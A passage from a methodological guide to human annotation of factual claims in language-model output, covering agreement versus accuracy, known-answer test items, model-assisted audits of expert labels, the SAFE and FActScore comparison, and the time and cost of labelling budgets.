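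Sometimes the right unit to resample is larger than a response. Niwa and colleagues had two models answer each question, and both answers may repeat the same false rumour or depend on the same government page. When they compared automatic checkers, they therefore resampled the 85 questions instead of the 1,738 claims in the test. If one annotator labelled many of the responses, that person's habits also affect all those labels, and resampling responses or questions can't show how much the results would change with a different annotator.

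The number of responses in an overlap sample therefore matters as much as the number of claims. Zhao and colleagues' sample of 786 claims would cover only about 13 people if the checked texts were as long as the biographies in one of their later experiments, which had about 60 claims each. Amatya and colleagues avoided this problem by taking at most one claim from each response, which makes the claims close to independent. But annotators then have to get to know a new prompt, and often a new person, for every claim they label.

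## Testing whether the labels are correct

Two annotators who agree on 90% of claims aren't necessarily right about 90% of them. With only two possible labels, one annotator must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 95%. It could be much lower, because the agreement figure doesn't show how many mistakes they share. If $A$ is the share of claims on which they agree, their average accuracy lies between

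$$\frac{1-A}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+A}{2}$$

When two annotators choose between two labels and agree on 90% of claims, their average accuracy can be anywhere from 5% to 95%. If they are equally careful and make mistakes independently, their accuracy is close to the top of this range. But they may share mistakes, such as assuming that Anna Berg, the invented nurse, closed her clinic because she lost the grant.

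To find shared mistakes, researchers need claims whose answers they already know, or a fresh judgment from someone with better evidence.

### Making claims with known answers

Huang and colleagues hid known-answer items among the sentences that their PhD-level experts checked. The researchers were not specialists in most of the experts' fields, so they created false items by altering real sentences from the reports. This takes less expertise than checking a claim from scratch, because the researcher only has to confirm that the change introduced an error. They modelled the changes on mistakes they had found in real reports:

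- A report credited one paper with a finding about how antibiotic resistance genes spread in soil, and another with a finding about how long they persist. The altered sentence swaps the two papers.
- A report gave the frequency of resistance genes as about one per 1,000 bacterial cells. The altered sentence gives one per 300.
- A study of people learning languages on Duolingo found that perseverance was one of several factors associated with better listening scores. The altered sentence calls it the primary factor and says that motivation and age had little influence.

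The correct items were sentences that cited a source and made a narrow claim, such as a single statistic. A language model and then a person checked that the source supported each sentence.

The final test set has 621 sentences from 15 reports, including 120 planted errors and 23 correct known-answer items. About a month after finishing, the experts learned which items these were and how the researchers had made them. They confirmed all but one of the 143 answers (99.3%). This check would have exposed badly made items, although it is easier to agree that a sentence is wrong after someone has pointed out the error.

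### How the experts did on their own

The experts working alone labelled 60.8% of the hidden items correctly, although they reported high confidence. Someone who marked every item unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 items were planted errors. The 60.8% therefore depends heavily on the mix of items and isn't an estimate of accuracy on ordinary claims.

Huang and colleagues report one figure for correct items and planted errors combined, but the counts limit how many of the errors the experts could have caught. The experts got 87 items right. If these included all 23 correct items, the experts caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87 errors, or 73%. They therefore missed at least a quarter of the planted errors.

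Without the planted errors, 27% of the sentences in the test set have a final label of "unsupported". The table shows what the experts' accuracy would be on a set with that share of unsupported sentences if planted errors were as hard to spot as natural ones.

| Correct items accepted | Planted errors caught | Accuracy when 27% of claims are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 80% | 57% | 74% |
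| 60% | 61% | 60% |
| 40% | 65% | 47% |

All four rows fit the published result. A project that uses known-answer items should report the two rates separately, so readers can work out the accuracy for any mix of claims.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. They may be easier because they have definite answers by design, while natural claims can be debatable. For example, one report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty, and an expert marked this Inconclusive because recent reviews hadn't established it. But planted errors may be harder to spot than an invented reference, because the researchers designed them to look plausible.

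The altered sentences may even have contained a clue. In two of the three examples above, the altered version printed in the paper lacks the original sentence's web link, whereas every correct item cited a source. If the experts saw the sentences in this form, a missing link could have made them suspicious.

### Auditing a model's verdicts

After the experts had labelled everything alone, Huang and colleagues had them audit the verdicts of automatic checkers. When a checker's verdict disagreed with the current label, the expert compared the reasons for each and changed the label only if the checker's evidence or reasoning was better. The experts knew that their own labels and the checker's verdicts both contained mistakes, but they did not know how accurate the checker was.

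They did this three times, first with SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent running on GPT-4.1, then with their own DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1, and finally with DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. Accuracy on the hidden items rose to 80.4% after the first audit, about 85% after the second and 90.9% after the third.

The experts clearly got better at finding errors. By the end, they must have caught at least 107 of the 120 planted errors (89%), compared with at most 73% when they worked alone. Their accuracy on the 23 correct items is less certain, because their 130 right answers could include all 23 of those items or as few as ten.

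The paper also includes a table that tracks each hidden item through an audit. The table's totals show that it covers only the first audit, and its percentages match whole numbers of items out of 143.

| Expert alone | Model | Expert after the audit | Share | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
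| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

When the experts' first label was right and the model's was wrong, the experts switched to the wrong label 17% of the time (2.8 of 16.1 percentage points). They corrected their own mistakes 80% of the time when the model was right (22.4 of 28.0 points). The 17% comes from only 23 items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 37%. Still, the experts resisted wrong verdicts far better than the crowd annotators whom Si and colleagues tested with GPT-3.5's explanations. Committing to a label before seeing the model's may have helped them.

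The first audit repaired none of the 16 errors that the expert and the model shared, because the protocol reopens a label only when a model disagrees with it. A better model can still expose these errors later. After the first audit, 28 labels were still wrong: the 16 shared errors, eight that the experts had failed to correct and four on which the model had misled them. After the third audit, only 13 labels were wrong, so the experts must have fixed at least 15 of the 28. At most 12 of those came from the other two groups, so at least three were shared errors.

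Auditing can also make labels worse if the experts are already accurate. Let $h$ be the experts' accuracy alone and $m$ the model's accuracy. If their mistakes are independent and the rates from the first audit still apply, accuracy changes by

$$0.80\,(1-h)\,m - 0.174\,h\,(1-m)$$

The first term is the share of labels that experts correct, and the second is the share that become wrong because of the model. The first model was right on 73% of the hidden items. With a model that accurate, auditing helps as long as the experts are right less than about 92% of the time. If they already label 95% of claims correctly, as careful annotators might with simple biographies, the same audit would lower their accuracy by one or two percentage points.

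### What else could explain the improvement

The experts reviewed the same reports over several rounds, and no comparison group did so without a model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from taking a second look or from getting to know the literature better.

The experts corrected most of the errors where the model was right. They corrected none where the model was also wrong, because the protocol didn't reopen those labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the corrections depended on the model's help, or whether a second look alone would have fixed the shared errors too.

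A fair comparison group would be slightly hard to set up because, with only two labels, telling annotators that a model disputes their label also reveals its verdict. Researchers could have half of the experts recheck a mixture of disputed and undisputed claims without telling them which are which, while the other half also see the model's reasons.

A model can be useful for choosing what to recheck, even without its reasons. In the first audit, 40 of the 63 disputed hidden items (63%) had a wrong label, compared with 16 of the other 80 (20%).

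The sample is also small. The test set has 15 reports and each expert checked three, which implies only five experts. To test whether a few unusual reports explained the results, Huang and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole reports. The last audit's gain of about five points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 7.9 points. This interval doesn't measure how much the gain would vary with a different group of experts.

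### Keeping labels open to revision

Huang and colleagues propose continuing to revise a benchmark's labels after publication. Each claim has a current label and written reasons for it. If a new checker disagrees with a label, it must submit its own evidence, and an auditor decides whether the case for the label or the case against it is stronger. The researchers score the checker only after that decision. Every published score needs the benchmark's version number, because the same verdicts can earn a different score after the labels are updated.

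The researchers replayed the three rounds with only a random subset of the disputes decided to find out how many the experts needed to audit. They left the other labels unchanged.

| Disputes audited | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 66.4% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 76.2% | 85.3% |
| 75% | 73.4% | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 85.3% | 90.9% |

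By the third round, auditing three quarters of the disputes was almost as good as auditing all of them. The researchers also tried a stricter rule, changing a label only if a second auditor, itself a model, agreed with the expert. This rule blocks some good changes as well as some bad ones. With it, accuracy was two points higher after the second round but 0.7 points (one item) lower after the third.

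A revisable benchmark can favour the systems whose answers are used to challenge its labels. The researchers used DeepFact-Eval to challenge the labels twice before publishing its score. They did not do this with several rival checkers, including VeriScore and SAFE, because they run an audit only when a new checker does better than the existing benchmark on the hidden items. If a rival was right about an ordinary claim and the label was wrong, the disagreement counted against the rival.

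Huang and colleagues acknowledge that labels could drift towards the reasoning or search habits of the models involved. The risk may grow because the researchers plan to have models do most of the auditing in future. In a trial with models as auditors, every pair was more accurate on the hidden items than the audited model alone. It mattered little whether the stronger model audited the weaker one or the reverse, which suggests that the models were limited more by the available evidence than by their ability to judge it. But two models that use the same search engine may miss the same paper, so the researchers plan to bring the experts back whenever accumulated updates have changed more than 5% of the labels.

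The hidden items will also become less useful over time. Results on them determine when an audit takes place and when the benchmark is good enough, so developers could end up tuning their systems to these 143 sentences. A benchmark that uses hidden items this way needs a supply of new ones.

### Relabelling ordinary claims

Known-answer items test the annotators, but to find wrong labels on the ordinary claims, someone has to judge those claims again, preferably without seeing the first label.

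The errors that a second person can find by relabelling depend on the evidence they receive. Niwa and colleagues' relabellers, for example, saw only the passage on which the original label was based, so they couldn't notice if someone had overlooked a better page.

Huang and colleagues also had their experts recheck the ordinary claims after about a month, and the experts gave the same label 92.7% of the time. This measures the experts' consistency rather than their correctness, because they were reviewing their own work and could see all the models' verdicts and reasons. If a model's reasoning had led an expert to a wrong label the first time, it could do so again.

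A more demanding test would give a new annotator the claim and the full response, but not the original label or selected evidence. The new annotator would also have more time to search than the original one had. Even a random sample of 100 claims would give a rough idea of how many labels need a closer look. Someone would still have to decide who was right when the two annotators disagreed.

### SAFE and the FActScore labels

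In the best-known test of this kind, *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared their automatic checker, SAFE, with the human labels from FActScore. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE matched the human label on 72% of roughly 16,000 claims. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was correct in 76. The researchers concluded that such systems can achieve "superhuman" performance as raters.

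If that sample is representative and one side was right in each dispute, the human labels were wrong on about 21% of all claims and SAFE was wrong on about 7%. Any mistakes they shared would add to both figures, because the sample left out the 72% of claims on which they agreed.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that calling SAFE "superhuman" might only mean it is better than an underpaid crowd worker. VentureBeat agreed that the test needed expert fact-checkers, and its article includes no reply from the researchers. Marcus's description is a little unfair, since FActScore's annotators had passed a fact-checking test. But they had only about 70 seconds per claim, so the comparison doesn't show how SAFE would do against professionals with enough time.

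The choice of source is a bigger problem. FActScore's annotators accepted only Wikipedia as evidence, whereas SAFE used Google Search. An annotator who correctly followed the Wikipedia rule would be marked wrong if the judge accepted evidence from another site. The 76% is hard to interpret because the VentureBeat article doesn't identify the judges or their sources.

Two later studies help estimate how much the source of evidence matters. Amatya and colleagues compared web and Wikipedia evidence. Zhao and colleagues tested automatic checkers, using student annotators who had full internet access.

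| Comparison on biography claims | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| SAFE with web search, and fact-checkers limited to Wikipedia | 72% |
| One program with web search, and the same program with Wikipedia | 73% to 76% |
| SAFE with web search, and students with web access | 84.5% |
| FActScore's checker with Wikipedia, and students with web access | 70.0% |

The range in the second row covers the models that wrote long answers. Changing only the source produced almost as much disagreement as there was between SAFE and the fact-checkers. This probably exaggerates the effect of the source, because the program searched only the subject's own article, while Min and colleagues' annotators could also use the rest of Wikipedia.

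SAFE's disagreement with human annotators fell from 28% to 15.5% when the annotators, like SAFE, could use the web. But Zhao and colleagues also used biographies from other models and took the majority label of three annotators, so web access wasn't the only difference. Their 786 claims also came from just 18 responses.

Evidence suggests that the source matters less. When Min and colleagues searched the web to recheck unsupported ChatGPT claims, they found support for only a tenth of them. If InstructGPT's Not-supported labels changed at the same rate, that would account for about four of the 28 points.

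In *FactAlign* (2024), Huang and Chen replaced SAFE's Google Search with a program that searched Wikipedia, and reported very little effect. The correlation between the two versions was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones. The counts could still differ considerably, because the correlation for supported claims would be 1 even if Wikipedia supported exactly four fifths as many claims as the web in every response. Huang and Chen also used a set of questions on 38 topics instead of biographies of obscure people.

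The source therefore explains some of the disputes, perhaps many, but these studies don't give a precise share. The clearest test would be to judge the same 100 disputes again under the Wikipedia rule.

SAFE also made mistakes unrelated to this rule. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, it rejected the correct claim that the film *City of God* was nominated for four Academy Awards. Its searches kept returning a snippet that listed 50 nominations across all awards, and it treated that total as the number of Academy Award nominations.

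### Auditing the labels of older datasets

Huang and colleagues also used DeepFact-Eval to look for errors in three older datasets: SciFact (scientific claims), ExpertQA (answers to specialist questions) and Factcheck-Bench (answers to general questions). They had people examine claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the dataset disagreed.

| Dataset | Claims tested | Disagreements | What the audit found |
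|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | In 12 cases, the dataset's own evidence did not support its label. Of the other 17, experts preferred the model's reasons in four and the dataset's in six, and couldn't decide seven. |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | The researchers judged 14 sentences uncheckable. Experts relabelled 30 of the other 76 and sided with the model on 28. |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | The researchers attributed 32 disagreements to faulty labels or unclear claims. |

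Some of the labels are clearly doubtful. SciFact marks as true the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer. The study cited as evidence found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it found a rare variant about twice as often in patients as in other women. Factcheck-Bench marks as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy.

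The audits had different safeguards. For SciFact, experts compared the two sets of reasons without being told which came from the dataset and which from the model, although the writing style might have given this away. For ExpertQA, the experts saw neither label, but they could use language models, so they might have made the same mistakes as DeepFact-Eval. For Factcheck-Bench, the researchers who had built the checker decided the disputes.

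The corrected scores also depend on generous assumptions. Huang and colleagues estimate that DeepFact-Eval's accuracy on SciFact rises from 84.6% to 94.7%. The higher figure counts all 12 labels with unsuitable evidence in the model's favour, although a label can be right even if its evidence is poor. It also assumes that the model was right in 40% of the 17 remaining disputes, including the seven that experts couldn't decide. Counting only the four disputes that experts decided in the model's favour gives 86.7%.

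The paper reports that the model's score on Factcheck-Bench rose from 82.0% to 93.0%. Crediting the model with all 32 faulty or unclear cases would give 98%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

All three audits examined only disagreements, so they could not find errors that the model and the dataset shared. For the same reason, a correction could only raise the model's score. On the known-answer items, the experts got 56 labels wrong on their own. The first model disputed 40 of these and agreed with 16, so an audit of disputes alone would have missed more than a quarter of the errors.

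DeepFact-Eval agreed with SciFact's labels on 159 claims. If eight of those labels were wrong, the model's estimated accuracy would fall from 94.7% to 90.4%. Researchers can check for such shared errors by adding a random sample of undisputed claims to the audit without telling the judges which claims are disputed. If a careful judge finds no errors in a sample of 60 undisputed claims, the rate of shared errors is probably below 5%.

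## Time, cost and how to spend a fixed budget

Second annotators, hidden test items and audits all take paid time, which a project could otherwise spend on checking more responses. The cost of a study is roughly

$$\text{cost} = \frac{P}{60} \times R \times (t_r + c \times a \times t_j) + F$$

where

- $P$ is the hourly price
- $R$ is the number of responses
- $t_r$ is the time in minutes that all annotators together spend reading one response and getting to know its subject
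- $c$ is the number of claims they label in each response
- $a$ is the number of annotators per claim
- $t_j$ is the time in minutes for one judgment
- $F$ is the cost of training, adjudication and management

If one annotator spends five minutes reading each response and three minutes checking each claim, 100 responses with 20 claims each take about 108 hours. At $25 an hour, that is about $2,700 before training and management. Having a second annotator check every claim would double that figure, because they have to read the responses too.

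### What published studies paid

Four studies report enough to compare their costs. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the others.

| Study | What people labelled | Hours | Dollars per hour | Total in dollars | Dollars per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, 2023 | About 505 biographies with 17,000 claims | About 100* | 15–25 | About 2,000* | 0.12* |
| Kamalloo and colleagues, 2023 | 4,532 answers for usefulness, 1,911 of them also for support | About 1,400 | 15.20 | About 21,300* | – |
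| Niwa and colleagues, 2026 | 1,952 claims, three times each | 294 | About 50* | 14,632 | 7.50 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 944 sentences, in up to four rounds | Over 400 | About 30 | About 12,000* | About 13* |

Niwa and colleagues give the fullest account of time and cost. Each of their 5,856 judgments took about three minutes and cost $2.50. That time includes reading the question and the response, but not splitting the response or searching for evidence, which software had done beforehand. The three annotators together spent about 104 minutes on an average response, at a cost of $86. The researchers paid the annotation company $50 an hour, so the annotators themselves probably earned less.

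The figure for Kamalloo and colleagues' HAGRID dataset is harder to interpret because it combines two tasks, judging usefulness and checking support. If one person did each task once per answer, and the second took three to five times as long as the first, each support check took 25 to 30 minutes. That seems long for short answers with two or three citations, so the hours may include training or repeated judgments. The researchers ran out of money before checking the other 2,621 answers for support, which would have cost another $16,000 to $20,000 at the same rate.

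Huang and colleagues count the hours of both their in-house annotators and the PhD students they recruited. The $12,000 total assumes that everyone's time cost $30 an hour. On that assumption, a sentence took about 25 minutes across all rounds.

Platform fees and quality checks can add a lot to the cost of crowd annotation. Roitero and colleagues paid 100 people £2 each to judge eight statements using full web pages, and another 100 people £1.80 each to judge eight using summaries, an average of about 24p per judgment. But two of the eight statements were quality checks, and fees brought the total to roughly £500, so each usable judgment cost about 42p.

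Hidden items with known answers are a similar expense. Huang and colleagues paid experts to judge 30 of them for every 100 ordinary sentences in their test set.

### Why one claim cost 12 cents and another $7.50

Niwa and colleagues paid about 64 times as much per claim as Min and colleagues. Three differences account for the gap.

| | Min and colleagues | Niwa and colleagues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
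| Judgments per claim | 1 for most of the data | 3 | 3 |
| Dollars per hour | About 20 | About 50 | 2.5 |
| Seconds per judgment | About 21, inferred from the price | 180 | 8.5 |
| Dollars per claim | 0.12 | 7.50 | 64 |

Min and colleagues reported a cost of $4 per response but not the time per judgment. At $20 an hour, the middle of their $15 to $25 pay range, $4 pays for 12 minutes. The three models' biographies averaged 34 claims, so each claim took about 21 seconds. Using the ends of the pay range instead gives 17 to 28 seconds. All of these estimates are well below the roughly 70 seconds that the two-hour limit allowed.

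The $4 probably covers only labelling the claims, not splitting the biography into them, because the paper gives the price at the end of its description of labelling and later attributes it to the time needed to validate each claim. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution*, annotators needed 35.7 seconds per sentence to refine drafted claims. At that rate, a biography of eight sentences would take almost five minutes. If the 12 minutes also included this work, each label would have taken only 13 seconds.

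The paper also gives two different totals for labelling the 6,500 biographies in its automatic evaluation. The total is $26,000 in most passages, which matches $4 each, but $65,000 in the conclusion, or $10 each. The higher figure may be left over from an earlier draft, but if it is correct, the time per claim would be 53 seconds.

Even 21 seconds is plausible for this material. Each task contained three biographies of the same person, with about 100 claims in total, and many could be settled from one Wikipedia page. Niwa and colleagues' annotators had up to ten web pages for each claim, and fewer claims to spread their reading over. They also had to label importance, copy out a passage and mark the words that were wrong.

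A new project should therefore time its own annotators instead of using another project's price per claim. A short pilot will probably overestimate the time per claim. In Roitero and colleagues' study, people took less time per statement as they went on.

### Cheaper audits in later rounds

Huang and colleagues' experts spent most of their time on the first set of labels. In each later round, they reviewed claims where an automatic checker's result conflicted with the current label.

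| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Estimated minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 621 | 65.5% | 17 |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% | 9 |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% | 5 |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% | 5 |

The last column assumes that the test set's share of the 400 hours was the same as its share of the claims. The researchers say that later rounds took less time because there were fewer disputes and the experts knew the reports and the literature better. The experts may also have become less thorough, or more willing to accept what the checker proposed, and we can't rule this out from the timings.

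The three audits added 53% to the cost of the first labels. Having a second expert label every claim from scratch would have added about 100%, if the researchers could have found one with the right specialism. The first audit raised accuracy on the hidden items by about 20 percentage points and took 21% of the experts' time. The last raised it by almost six points and took less than 6%. The gain per hour therefore stayed about the same, probably because each round used a stronger checker. Another round with the same checker would probably gain less per hour.

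### What automatic checkers cost

Zhao and colleagues reported the cost of checking biographies with three checkers: the automatic version of FActScore, SAFE, and their own BAFE. Huang and colleagues reported the cost of checkers for research reports, including two general research agents, SmolAgents and GPT-Researcher. Their estimates use OpenAI's prices from December 2025.

| Checker | Year of estimate | Unit | Cost in dollars |
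|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's checker | 2025 | One biography | 0.02 |
| BAFE | 2025 | One biography | 0.07 |
| SAFE | 2025 | One biography | 0.49 |
| GPT-Researcher | 2025 | One sentence of a report | 0.18 |
| SmolAgents | 2025 | One sentence of a report | 0.62 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten sentences at a time | 2025 | One sentence of a report | 0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one sentence at a time | 2025 | One sentence of a report | 1.16 |

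SAFE costs more than the other two biography checkers because it searches the web five times for each claim. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs one web search only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim. SAFE also took almost 29 minutes per biography, compared with about seven for BAFE and 40 seconds for FActScore's checker. All three ran their steps one after another, so running them in parallel would shorten the wait.

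Automated checkers are much cheaper than human annotators for biographies. Min and colleagues' annotators cost about eight times as much as SAFE and almost 200 times as much as FActScore's checker. The gap is smaller for research reports, where an expert's first judgment of a sentence cost roughly $8.30 by the estimate above, about seven times as much as DeepFact-Eval. Using DeepFact-Eval to check 300 sentences in a report would still cost almost $350. Checking ten related sentences together would reduce this to $63, with some loss of accuracy.

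Using a strong checker to challenge human labels also adds to the cost of an audit. At these prices, running DeepFact-Eval on all 621 sentences for the second audit would have cost about $720, compared with about $610 for the experts' time in that round.

Researchers still need human labels to find out how far to trust a checker, and collecting them can cost more than running the checker. Zhao and colleagues used 2,358 human judgments to test the biography checkers. At Niwa and colleagues' price, these would cost about $5,900, enough to run SAFE on about 12,000 biographies.

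### More responses or more claims from each

A project with a budget for 2,000 judgments could label 20 claims from each of 100 responses, or five from each of 400. The second plan usually gives a more precise average, because claims from the same response are not independent, so each additional one adds less new information.

The margin of error for a model's precision is approximately

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N} \times \bigl(1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

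where $p$ is the share of claims that are supported, $N$ the number of judgments and $m$ the number of claims labelled per response. The within-response correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in labels that comes from differences between responses. It is 0 if all responses are equally accurate and 1 if each response is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

If 80% of claims are supported and the correlation between claims in the same response is 0.1, checking 20 claims from each of 100 responses gives a margin of error of ±3.0 percentage points. Checking 5 claims from each of 400 responses gives ±2.1 points. If the claims were independent, the margin would be ±1.8 points for either design.

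The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. It means the true precision of individual responses varies around 80% with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The 0.1 that Zhao and colleagues found for neighbouring errors is a different quantity because it leaves out differences between biographies.

Some sets of prompts will have a higher correlation. If ChatGPT's precision fell evenly from 80% to 16% across Min and colleagues' five categories of fame, those differences alone would give a correlation of about 0.2. At a correlation of 0.25, the two plans would have margins of ±4.2 and ±2.5 points. A pilot with ten claims from each of 20 responses would give a rough estimate of the correlation.

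Spreading the judgments over more responses also takes more reading time. At five minutes per response, the plan with 400 responses needs 25 more hours than the plan with 100. The table compares plans that all take 108 hours, assuming three minutes per judgment and a correlation of 0.1.

| Claims per response | Responses, if reading takes 5 minutes | Margin | Responses, if reading takes 30 minutes | Margin |
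|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | ±3.0 | 72 | ±3.5 |
| 10 | 186 | ±2.5 | 108 | ±3.3 |
| 5 | 325 | ±2.3 | 144 | ±3.5 |
| 2 | 591 | ±2.4 | 181 | ±4.3 |
| 1 | 812 | ±2.8 | 197 | ±5.6 |

The number of claims per response that gives the smallest margin for a fixed amount of time is

$$m^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{t_r}{t_j} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With one annotator per claim, the best number is about four claims if reading takes five minutes and nine or ten if it takes half an hour. The exact number matters little because the margin changes slowly around the best value. For short responses, anything from two to ten claims works well.

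The calculation assumes that the time per judgment doesn't depend on how many claims the annotator labels. In practice, an annotator who has found the right Wikipedia page for one claim can often use it to judge the next few. The time spent finding that page should therefore count as reading time, which may then be much longer than it takes to read a 150-word biography.

A small number of responses limits precision, even when they contain many sentences. On Huang and colleagues' test set of 15 reports, DeepFact-Eval was 14.7 points more accurate than GPT-Researcher, with a 95% interval of 7.4 to 23.3 points when resampling by report. Treating the 621 sentences in those reports as independent would have given a margin of only about five points either way.

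Giving every model the same prompts is an inexpensive way to gain precision, because a difficult prompt lowers every model's score and its effect partly cancels out when the scores are compared.

### Labelling part of a response

Checking only five claims from a longer response is a form of partial labelling, which Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested in *LongEval* on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. They split the summaries into short units, mostly clauses, and three freelancers judged whether the source supported each one. The researchers then recalculated the scores from random samples of 10% to 90% of these judgments.

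Scoring the summaries on half the units ranked them in nearly the same order as scoring them on all the units (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation where 1 means an identical order, was 0.89). Some of this agreement is expected because the full score includes the judgments from the half. Annotators' scores for the same summary differed more as the fraction of units judged got smaller.

Partial scores were more accurate when each annotator had a different random selection of units. Three people who each label a random half of a summary cover about 88% of it between them, compared with 50% if they all label the same half. But any two of them share only about a quarter of the units, which leaves fewer labels for measuring agreement.

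Halving the number of judgments doesn't halve the time, because raters still have to read the whole story. The stories averaged about 5,200 words, which takes around 20 minutes to read. If a summary has 20 units and each takes a minute to judge, labelling half of them reduces the total from 40 minutes to 30. Krishna and colleagues took their partial scores from people who had labelled every unit, so they did not measure how much time partial labelling saves.

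Labeling only some of a response's claims also gives too imprecise a score to judge that response individually. If 16 of 20 claims are supported and an annotator labels a random ten, the score's margin of error is about ±18 percentage points. These errors largely average out over hundreds of responses, but a team that wants to flag individual bad responses should label every claim in each response.

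Checking only a sample of claims is harder when a claim's label depends on other claims. In the Ylona Garcia example, an annotator who receives only the claim that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television show must first check whether she appeared in it. The guideline should therefore tell annotators to check such earlier claims even when they are not in the sample.

Asking for one overall rating of each response is even cheaper. Krishna and colleagues compared this with labelling every unit. On a 100-point scale, different people's overall ratings of the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points, compared with 7.8 for scores built from units. If annotators' errors are independent, averaging about three overall ratings would reduce the noise to the level of one unit-by-unit score. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so overall ratings may be enough for a rough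 ranking, but they don't show where the errors are.

### Choosing important and risky claims

Random sampling spends much of the budget on claims that are minor or obviously right. Huang and colleagues instead rated each claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (essential to the report's argument), then set a quota for each level. In their example, 40% of the sample comes from level 5, 35% from level 4, 20% from level 3, 5% from level 2 and none from level 1. Within each level, they oversampled claims that SmolAgents had marked as unsupported or uncertain.

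Selecting flagged claims more often finds more errors per hour, but the sample's error rate no longer equals the report's. Suppose an automatic checker flags 40 of a report's 200 claims. Half of the flagged claims are wrong, as are 5% of the others, so the report's true error rate is 14%. If flagged claims are three times as likely to be selected, a sample of 40 will contain about 17 flagged claims and 23 others, and about 24% of the sample will be wrong.

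Weighting can correct this if the researchers record each claim's chance of selection. The 17 flagged claims represent 40 in the report, so each counts as 2.4 claims, while each of the other 23 counts as seven. The weighted error rate is again about 14%. The 40 sampled claims give about as precise an estimate as 63 chosen at random, because more of the judgments go to the group where the outcome is least certain. This gain would disappear if the checker's flags had little to do with real errors.

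Weighting can't correct for claims that had no chance of being selected. If the quota for level 1 is zero, even a weighted average describes only the other levels. Adding a few randomly chosen level 1 claims would fix this at little cost.

Huang and colleagues' experts ultimately judged 27% of the ordinary test sentences unsupported. The selection favoured likely errors, so this figure is not the error rate of AI research reports, and the rate across all sentences was probably lower.

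The choice of checker for selecting claims can also distort comparisons between checkers. SmolAgents helped select the claims on which Huang and colleagues later scored it, and the test set overrepresents claims it had rejected. If its rejections were less reliable than its acceptances, its score would be lower than on a random sample. It would be safer to select claims with a checker that isn't part of the comparison.

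### When to pay for a second annotator

Labeling another response usually improves an estimate of a model's average precision more than having a second annotator label the same response. Suppose two plans each need 2,000 judgments and 400 readings of a response. In the first, one annotator labels five claims from each of 400 responses, which gives a margin of ±2.1 points. In the second, two annotators label the same five claims from each of 200 responses, and their labels are averaged. The second plan's margin is ±2.8 points if the annotators agree on 90% of claims, and still ±2.6 if they agree on only 80%.

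A second label can only reduce the noise from annotators' individual judgments, while another response also reduces the uncertainty that comes from which subjects happened to be sampled. Second labels may become the better choice if new responses are expensive to obtain. Huang and colleagues' experts, for instance, had to write specialist questions before there were any responses to check.

These margins don't include consistent differences in strictness between annotators. If one person labels every response, adding more responses won't average out how strict or lenient that person is. Dividing the responses at random among several annotators makes the results depend less on any one person, at no extra labelling cost. The project still needs an overlap sample, labelled by more than one annotator, to measure how much they differ. Labelling a tenth of the data twice, as Min and colleagues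 did, adds about 10% to the labelling cost.

A second annotator is worth more when the labels will be used to test automatic checkers, because a wrong label can count against a checker that was right. Asking a third person only when the first two disagree saves money. With two possible labels, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't change the outcome when two people agree. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this takes an average of 2.18 judgments per claim instead of three. At $2.50 a judgment, the cost per claim falls from $7.50 to $5.45.

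Skipping a third annotator is riskier when the first two agree on a label such as NotEnoughInfo, because both may have missed a passage that a third would have found. Under Niwa and colleagues' merging rule, that third label would override the other two. A project could pay for a third search only on claims that the first two annotators left unsettled.

Another way to save money is to limit second labels to the claims that an automatic checker disputes, plus a random sample of the rest.

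### A worked budget

At $25 an hour, a $5,000 budget pays for 200 hours of work. If reading each response takes five minutes and each judgment takes three, the project could label five claims from each of 400 responses in about 133 hours, leaving a third of its time for other work.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| First labels for 2,000 claims | 133 |
| Second annotator for 40 of the responses | 13 |
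| 200 known-answer claims | 10 |
| Training four people for four hours each | 16 |
| Adjudicating 30 disputes, at ten minutes each | 5 |
| Management and a small reserve | 23 |
| Total | 200 |

The first labels cost $1.67 per claim, but the whole project costs $2.50 per claim. If the researchers manage the project themselves, the budget may omit their time, so published costs can be lower than what another team would have to pay.

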